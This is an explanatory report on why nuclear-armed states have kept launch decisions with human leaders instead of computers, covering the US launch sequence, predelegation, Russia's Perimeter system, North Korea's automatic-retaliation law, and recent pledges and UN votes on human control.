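# Why nuclear powers have refused to delegate launch decisions to computers

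## What delegating a launch decision to a computer would mean

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In each, launch authority, the recognised power to order the use of those weapons, belongs to a political leader or a small group around one. As far as the public record shows, none of the nine lets a computer decide on its own to launch. Machines have nonetheless done much of the surrounding work for decades, including watching for missile launches, estimating where the missiles will land and carrying orders to the forces. States have withheld one step in this long sequence from computers. That step is easiest to identify in the United States, where officials and researchers have described the sequence in detail.

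### A launch in the United States, minute by minute

The sequence depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns its leaders and orders its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, air and space systems in the American version. If Russia fired many land-based missiles at the United States, they would arrive in around 30 minutes, according to a companion primer on launch authority. Missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that time.

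Machines do nearly all the detection of a missile attack. Infrared satellites register the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to three headquarters: the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Knight-Boyle estimates in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that the president could hear of the attack within minutes of the launch.

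People become involved at the assessment stage. Warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real, and analysts weigh the data against the international situation. A rule called dual phenomenology requires confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But the radars have a range of only about 3,000 miles and might not detect the missiles until about ten minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this time pressure could choose to launch before the radar data came in.

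Meanwhile, a conference call begins on secure lines. Normally, more senior people join as the alarm looks more serious, but in a massive surprise attack the duty officer at the Pentagon or the head of STRATCOM would probably bring in the president immediately. The head of STRATCOM would explain the options. If the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land, some analysts estimate there would be less than ten minutes to hear the briefing and choose.

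The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. A military aide follows him everywhere with the "football", a briefcase that holds a book of prepared strike plans. He can pick one, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait. Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), the designers of this system wanted to remove obstacles to a president's decision, not to create a process of deliberation.

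To authenticate the order, the president answers a challenge from the command center with a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code only proves that the speaker is the president and does not unlock any weapons. The command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, this step takes about one minute. Communications networks deliver the message to the crews within seconds, and relay aircraft can take over if the ground stations are destroyed.

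The crews check the message against sealed cards in their safes. On land, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew enters the plan number into a computer, which targets the missiles, and at the set time both officers turn their keys. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, so the other three could refuse without stopping the launch. The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine launch takes about 15 minutes and requires four people, including the captain, and nobody can recall a missile launched from land or sea.

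### How much the clock really dictates

Most accounts of nuclear launch focus on the ten-minute decision, which is also when a faster, automatic reply looks most tempting. In 2018 Congress asked for a study of whether presidents could have more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, produced *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). The team read internal documentation, interviewed 33 experts and tried out its ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises.

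Chambers and colleagues divide the decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and comparing courses of action, and directing the force. Leaders can move back and forth between the first two as they learn more, and a launch is only one possible result, so the team rejects the common picture of a conveyor belt from warning to launch. The time available depends heavily on the reason for haste. After an adversary's limited nuclear strike in a regional war, the United States might feel pressure to answer within hours or days. If it wanted to destroy an adversary's weapons before their use, it might have hours or only minutes. The limit of a few minutes applies most clearly when an attack threatens to destroy American missiles, or the means of commanding them, before anyone can use them. The team considers this third case the least likely and the most dangerous.

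They recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly while improving warning, training and the survivability of the forces. They judge it extremely unlikely that the United States would launch a massive strike when no real attack was under way. False alarms have happened. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a phantom Soviet attack. Staff identified every such warning as false before it came to a presidential decision. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few caught errors are weak evidence of how well the same checks would work during a war. The team concedes that many of its conclusions are subjective. The Union of Concerned Scientists also considers cases that require an immediate decision exceptional, and argues that more people should therefore be involved in all other cases.

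A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used its own nuclear weapons. In its most ambitious form, it aims to destroy those weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after such an attack. Submarines give the United States most of its confidence that it could retaliate, because they are very hard to find on patrol, while missile silos cannot move. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut its links to its forces before it can order retaliation. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time, since submarines are of little help if nobody is left to order them to launch.

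One answer to these fears is launch on warning, in which a state fires after its sensors report an incoming attack but before the attack lands. The United States keeps this option open. But presidents don't have to use it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that they need not rely on it.

Strategists also divide nuclear threats into deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from doing something, and compellence, which aims to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to.

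### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

People use "automating" nuclear launch to mean quite different things. One is decision support, in which software sorts warnings, drafts options or advises, while a person decides. Chambers and colleagues describe one such tool, then under development for the president. Without it, the president would have to rely on a voice or video call in the tightest situations. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton, a former head of STRATCOM, spoke of using AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

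In automatic transmission, machines carry a launch order to the forces only after a person has given it, even if the usual headquarters have been destroyed. Until 1991 the United States kept the rockets of its Emergency Rocket Communications System ready to do this. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares them with the rockets of Perimeter, Russia's system of last resort, which also depends on officers to give the order.

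Predelegation is permission given in advance for someone other than the leader to order the use of nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower first approved it in 1956, for air defence forces facing a bomber attack on American territory. Automated launch means that a system, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons with no further human decision.

The Russian attack from the earlier example would play out differently in each:

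| Arrangement | After the sensors report the missiles | Who or what decides to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software estimates the size of the attack and displays possible replies. The president questions the advisers and picks a reply, or none. | The president |
| Automatic transmission | The president orders a strike. Machines relay the order to the crews, even if the Pentagon has since been hit. | The president |
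| Predelegation | A commander tries to reach the president and fails, checks the standing instructions, and then orders a strike or holds back. | The commander |
| Automated launch | A computer finds that the sensor data meet the conditions in its program and fires the missiles. | The computer, on conditions that people set earlier |

In practice, the line between delegating to people and delegating to a computer is less clear. From 1957 to 1968, American standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for an "automatic" full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders were an extreme form of predelegation, and people rather than a computer would have carried them out. But an officer whose instructions leave no room for judgement acts much like a program, except that he can doubt the report he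 receives or refuse to act. President Johnson cut the orders back in October 1968 after all the advisers at a meeting on the subject recommended it.

Each British prime minister writes four "letters of last resort", one for each commander of a missile submarine. In the past, officials have offered prime ministers options that included retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under allied command, and leaving the choice to the commander. An instruction to retaliate is a human order with a long delay, while leaving the choice to the commander is predelegation.

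People would still have to write the conditions for an automated launch and switch the system on. The computer would then determine, at the moment of the attack, whether the conditions had really been met and whether the response should go ahead. People still made that judgement in 1979 and 1980, when the warning system reported attacks that were not happening. With automated launch, nobody would confer about false data before the missiles were launched, so any protection against such errors would have to be in the program already.

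### Always and never

Every state with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when the proper authority orders their use and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. The two aims conflict because a safeguard that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with the capital.

Locks and codes help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a crew from using a warhead until they receive the right code from higher command. The United States, Russia, France and Pakistan are known to have controls of this kind. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the codes that open these locks from authenticating codes, such as the one on the president's card, which show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it.

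Two-person rules also serve the "never" requirement. They may require two officers to turn keys together, a second official to verify the order, or two separate chains of command, for instance one for missiles and one for warheads. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains the effect by distinguishing authority from ability. An American president has the authority to launch but cannot physically fire anything, while the crews can fire only on the president's order. All the nuclear states except North Korea, about which outsiders know little, claim to require two people at some point in the process.

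Dispersal and predelegation serve the "always" side. Spreading weapons among submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers makes them harder to destroy in a single attack, but it also weakens central control over them. American submarine crews were technically able to launch without an outside code until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting its submarine missiles with a coded control device. Britain has never thought such locks necessary on its submarines and relies instead on requiring several people to act together. The problem is harder for China, which as of 2019 still stored its warheads apart from its missiles. That precaution works very well on land but is impossible for a submarine on patrol.

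Predelegation protects retaliation against decapitation in a similar way, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. In January 1961, Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might begin "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". American presidents gradually withdrew these permissions, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992. Better communications and warning helped make that possible, because the president could expect to reach the forces in time.

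Automated launch would favor the "always" requirement, that weapons can be launched when needed, as far as possible, because it needs no surviving leader and no crew can refuse to take part. But a two-person rule works only because the second person can withhold a key. A state that removed the crew would therefore eliminate the delay but also lose part of its protection under the "never" requirement, that weapons are not launched by accident or without authorization.

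### Who holds the authority elsewhere

Nuclear states disagree on how many people should share the decision. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, places them on a range from one person to a group. The United States is at the one-person end, and Britain, France and North Korea are also highly centralised. China, India, Pakistan and Israel have more collective systems, and Russia seems to fall in between. Lewis and Tertrais sort them partly by form of government. They group Britain with India, Pakistan and Israel, where prime ministers customarily decide with colleagues, and they regard France and Russia as the closest to the American model.

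Accounts of who decides in Britain differ depending on whether they look at law or at custom. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, but during the Cold War the government reportedly treated it as a collective decision of senior ministers. Russian military doctrine gives the decision to the president, who prepares the authorisation with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. It is unclear from outside whether he could go ahead without them. In China the power belongs to the Central Military Commission, which as of 2019 had seven members. Xi Jinping was the only civilian among them, and Lewis and Tertrais suspected that the decision would really be his. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that the authority is concentrated in a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed country.

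Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries doubt the threats of a state that leaves launch decisions to a council, even though a council takes longer to decide than one person. However, no nuclear-armed state has yet had to answer a nuclear attack.

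## What nuclear states have refused to delegate and what they have delegated

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements, which differ in scope, and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. In December 2025, none of the nine voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems.

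| State | Public statement on human control | Vote in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases | Against |
| United Kingdom | June 2022: "human political control" at all times | Against |
| France | August 2022: joint commitment with the United States and Britain, cited again in 2026 | Against |
| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Against |
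| China | November 2024: affirmed, with the United States, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | February 2026: decisions "will remain under human control" | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of 2024: supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

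### The American, British and French pledges

Britain made the first commitment in June 2022, when it promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Two months later, in a joint paper to a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises Britain, France, the United States, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, the first three committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October 2022 the Biden administration put nearly the same promise into its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, and added that a human would stay "in the loop".

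Under a 2012 Defense Department definition, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person to select the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. A system that launched unless the president pressed a cancel button within five minutes would therefore break the American promise to keep a human in the loop. It might not break a looser promise of "human control", because the president could have stopped the launch.

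Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested such a statement at the White House in mid-2021. A government commission on AI had recommended something similar that year. Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would use AI for nuclear decisions. McGuire thinks the sentence may have got into the review because the department had bigger disputes to settle. If he is right, the promise changed little for the United States, since the officials who accepted it had no plan to do otherwise.

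McGuire also rejects the common reading that the United States promised to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. He wants AI throughout that system, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president, because he expects it to improve early warning and detection. STRATCOM has moved partway in this direction. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

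In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated the promise in its national report to the NPT review conference. The new wording omits "all actions critical to" but still covers both informing and executing the president's decisions. The change may only be an abridgement, and the Arms Control Association treats the statement as a reaffirmation.

Congress added its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. It declared as national policy that the use of AI should not weaken the existing principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". Although the provision is part of a statute, it is only a statement of policy. It uses the word "should", does not ban any particular system, and sets no penalty for building one. American courts generally do not treat such declarations as enforceable duties.

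The section is also narrower than the executive's promise in one respect, because it protects the execution of a presidential decision but does not address how far software may shape that decision beforehand. Its plain wording would still count against an American system that fired by itself on orders the president had programmed in advance, since no person would act at the moment of execution.

### The Biden–Xi understanding and what came after it

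In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the three Western pledges, according to The News. Russia did not join a common statement, but China partly did. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The two governments' first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva that May, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions.

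Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Washington had worked for a couple of years to get a Chinese statement. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," he said of the result. The Americans got the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, which Vaddi counts as a success. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Western pledge, it does not mention the warning and advice on which a leader would base that decision. China has since used broader language about AI weapons in general. A November 2025 white paper called for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems".

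Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in late 2026. Before their Washington summit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and would not negotiate limits. At the White House, Xi asked that AI development remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), but he was speaking of AI in general. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), to hold another exchange by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

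After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure "that AI remains under human control". Neither Bessent's nor Xi's reported words mention nuclear weapons.

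A nuclear launch is a major military action by any definition, so Bessent's version would cover it, along with much else that Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding left out. But his version has weaker support than theirs, because it comes from a minister's television interview and the reported Chinese wording is much more general. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation would be enough.

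Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, affirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports no concrete arms control agreement beyond that. Elbalad News' *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026) lists the statement's other subjects as oil supplies, reform of the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. AI is not among them.

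### Russia, India, Pakistan and the two silent states

Russia prefers to describe its own practice rather than adopt shared wording. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over AI weapons "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Russia went further on nuclear weapons in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, saying that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role under strict oversight by the highest leadership. This wording still allows extensive automation around the people involved.

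India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament, told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. Pakistan has supported other states' commitments. With the three Western powers, it also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats those powers' wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions.

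Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and a promise about who decides to launch them would confirm that it has them. Its silence is therefore poor evidence about its command system. North Korea openly claims nuclear weapons and has passed a law about automatic retaliation, so its silence on human control deserves more attention.

### Why none of the nine voted for the UN resolution

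On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. It also urges the nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Six nuclear-armed states voted no, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

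States could vote against this text without supporting automated launch. In *Explanation of vote* (2025), a French diplomat speaking also for the United States and Britain objected that the draft did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but restated the three countries' commitment to human control. Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) found China's reasoning similar, although China abstained. Pakistan complained that the draft ignored both risks outside nuclear command and how much states differ in what they disclose about their systems.

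Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The votes fit this explanation. Four of the six nuclear-armed opponents, the United States, Britain, France and Russia, have been willing to announce their own policies, but the resolution asked them to apply those policies across the whole command system and to inform others how they were doing so. American resistance extends beyond nuclear weapons. In 2025 the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) recounts that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime".

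Talks have continued without producing a common rule. Governments and outside organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 under that broader resolution. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The NPT review conference had ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so its members adopted no joint text that could have included human control. At a meeting in early December, 75 states that back the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control over those weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports.

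### Perimeter

The best-known exception to the refusal, or apparent exception, is Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union began developing it in 1974 and put it into service in January 1985. Soviet planners feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines near the coast, could kill the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation. Valery Yarynich, one of the developers, later described how the system was meant to work:

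1. In peacetime Perimeter lies mostly dormant. During a crisis a high official switches it on.
2. The system then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If the readings point to an explosion, it checks its communication links to the war room of the General Staff. If the links still work and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. The designers took working links to mean that officials who could order a counterattack were still alive.
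4. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If those officers decide to launch, they fire command rockets. These fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about the fourth step. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all missiles automatically in response to a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, even if every command centre had been destroyed. Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser at the General Staff, said the same year that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers but found them too dangerous, and that better early warning and readier missiles had also made them unnecessary. Viktor Surikov, from a leading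 missile research institute, said in 1993 that engineers had designed the automatic version but that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it.

Vitaly Katayev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that the Dead Hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s and not completely automatic, because someone had to activate it by hand. Activation is only the first step, and a system that an official must switch on is still an automated launch system if nobody has to decide anything afterwards. Some of the disagreement may come from witnesses who used "automatic" for different parts of the sequence.

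On balance, the evidence suggests that the system relies on a human crew to launch. Yarynich, who worked on it, gave a specific account of where authority goes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also concludes that a launch needs final human input. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in the bunker and says that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic design but dismissed it as crazy. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described a chain in 1993 that seemed to run from the sensors to the rockets without a pause, but by 2007 he was calling the system "semi-automatic". Korobushin is the main witness for the automatic version, but his account is doubtful because, according to Surikov, he advised Akhromeyev to reject it.

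Nearly all of this comes from interviews, many of them with retired officials in the early 1990s. A commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still worked, but the old interviews don't cover any changes Russia has since made to its software. The system remains useful as a threat regardless. In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump. Trump said that in response he had ordered two submarines to move.

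If Yarynich's account is right, launch authority passes to people, but a machine determines that the national command has fallen silent and that the crew may therefore launch. No computer does this in the American sequence. The officers in the bunker could refuse, but they would have few ways to check the sensor readings and no superior to ask. Yarynich thought Perimeter could help peacetime leaders facing a doubtful warning, because they could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. A few American strategists have since proposed a counterpart for the United States.

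### Orders left with officers

American predelegation also passed authority from the president to others when he might be dead or out of reach, but people judged whether that moment had come. After the first permission for air defence in 1956, President Eisenhower approved broader instructions in 1957, and officials worked out the details for senior commanders over the next two years. The commanders could use nuclear weapons in defined cases of attack when there was no time to get the president's decision. Kennedy left the arrangement in place despite Bundy's warning about a commander acting on his own.

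From 1961 to 1990 the United States also kept a command post in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Computers and radios helped him communicate with the forces, but he had to judge for himself whether his superiors were gone. Perimeter's designers assigned that judgment to sensors and a test of communication links.

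The closest the United States came to delegating launch to a program was Furtherance, the orders for an "automatic" full response that President Johnson cut back in 1968. Even under these orders, a commander had to establish that the president was dead or missing and that an attack was under way, so authority still passed to a person.

Britain's letters of last resort depend on a similar judgement. A submarine commander opens the prime minister's letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government at home. The tests for this are secret, but one is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves office. A letter that orders retaliation shares a drawback with a computer program, because the prime minister wrote it without knowing how the war would begin. But it takes the commander and several of the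 crew to carry out the order, and they may know things about the war that the prime minister did not.

### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state that has openly written automatic retaliation into law. In September 2022 its parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, if an attack endangers the command and control system, the forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. An earlier law, from 2013, had allowed nuclear use only on the final order of the supreme commander.

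The article may direct officers to carry out a prepared plan without waiting for a new order, which would make it similar to Furtherance, but public. Or it may describe equipment that launches the missiles itself. The law mentions no computer and refers to a plan for the forces to execute, which suggests the first reading, so authority probably passes to officers. This conclusion is less certain than those about the American and British cases, where declassified documents or former officials describe the procedure.

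The trigger is also broader than the leader's death. An attack need only endanger the command system, and a person or a machine would have to decide when the danger was great enough. In September 2023 North Korea wrote the development of its nuclear forces into its constitution. The amendment raised the nuclear programme's legal status but did not specify who or what would carry out the automatic strike.

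### What outsiders can check

The pledges and votes are public, but no pledge is a treaty commitment to keep a person in the launch decision. A government could withdraw its pledge with a new statement, as the United States could withdraw the one in its posture review. The General Assembly's resolution is not legally binding, and section 1638 applies only to the United States.

The states have not agreed on what their promise of human control means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments may equate human control with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. Governments have also not specified which actions people must perform. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce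 the principle.

Even with better definitions, human control over launches would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and arms control inspectors have counted warheads, but whether a launch computer needs a person's approval depends on code and settings that can't be checked from outside. A state is unlikely to show these to an adversary, who could use the knowledge to disable its forces. Even if it did, it could install different software the next day. Vaddi calls the use of AI in each country's armed forces "a well-kept secret", and researchers are only beginning to propose ways to make human control testable.

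Past secrecy is a reason for caution about the claim that states have refused to hand the final step of a launch to machines. The US and Soviet governments both secretly arranged for retaliation without a new decision by their leaders. The public did not know of Furtherance while it was in force, and Perimeter became widely known only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Later evidence mostly showed that officers would have taken the final step, which gives some support to the claim. But that evidence took decades to emerge, and it concerns systems built long before modern AI.

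## The view that the decision belongs to political leaders

One explanation for the refusal is that ordering a nuclear strike is a prerogative, a power that belongs to an office and that its holder exercises by personal judgement. On this view, leaders keep the power from machines, as they keep it from generals and legislatures, because no other power in the state matters as much and politicians rarely give such powers away. This explanation has little to do with what computers can do. The origins of the prerogative are clearest in the American record, where it began as a quarrel between civilians and soldiers, years before anyone could have built a machine to make the decision.

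### Truman takes the decision from the military

President Truman did not choose the dates on which the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project that built the bomb, later said that people wrongly imagined a formal document in which the president named a place and a date. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that it is unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession.

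On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and could be used within about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on it: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Presidential control thus began when Truman halted atomic bombing that the military was ready to continue on its own timetable.

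The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 strengthened this control indirectly by putting the bombs in the custody of a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". The act did not specify who could order their use. But *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that the armed forces could not use weapons they did not have. Custody therefore gave the president control in practice. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) still lists this power among the legal foundations of the president's authority, alongside the constitutional role of commander in chief.

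The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a government policy on atomic warfare and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorise the use of the bomb. On 21 July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal requested custody of the whole stockpile. According to Wellerstein (2025), Forrestal argued that divided control risked "mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack, and that troops needed to be familiar with a weapon before they used it. He added that the military could disperse the bombs for faster delivery and help to improve their design. Much of this case rested on speed and reliability under attack, as later arguments for automation would.

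Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used to wipe out "women and children and unarmed people". According to a note of the discussion, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), he also said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had turned Forrestal down. In a public statement on 24 July, which the Truman Library (1948) reproduces, he gave the constitutional reason that a free society places civil authority above military power.

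The National Security Council answered Royall in September with a paper known as NSC-30, which concluded that the chief executive would decide on the use of atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". Truman tacitly approved it, and Wellerstein calls it the first official document to establish the president's sole authority. The council also advised against deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances to use the bomb, reasoning that nobody could forecast a future war well enough and that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". A program for automated launch would require such a decision in advance. The council also gave this advice because it feared that open discussion would make Soviet leaders doubt the American threat, and because it did not want to put the moral question to the public before an emergency.

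On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, Wellerstein describes how custody of the bombs passed from civilians to the military through many small decisions. Presidents gave up possession of the weapons but kept the authority to order their use. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command", according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to restrict a president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

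In this history, a leader kept the decision from other people. Truman worried that officers were too eager to use the bomb, but a computer has no such eagerness. Showing that leaders would be just as unwilling to share the decision with a machine requires a further argument.

### Singer's political argument

Peter W. Singer, an American political scientist who writes about technology and war (not the moral philosopher of the same name), takes this view in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He thinks no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. He mentions technical and legal obstacles but accepts that technology may advance and that governments may change or ignore laws. Even then, he thinks, using nuclear weapons will remain a decision of politics and war.

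According to Singer, AI could start a nuclear war only if a leader followed its advice against their own judgement during a crisis, or had turned the decision over to it beforehand. He considers both extremely unlikely. He argues that nobody expects a president to let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, and a nuclear strike would be the most important decision of a president's life. Politicians seldom lack confidence in their own judgement, so there is little reason to expect them to defer to a machine.

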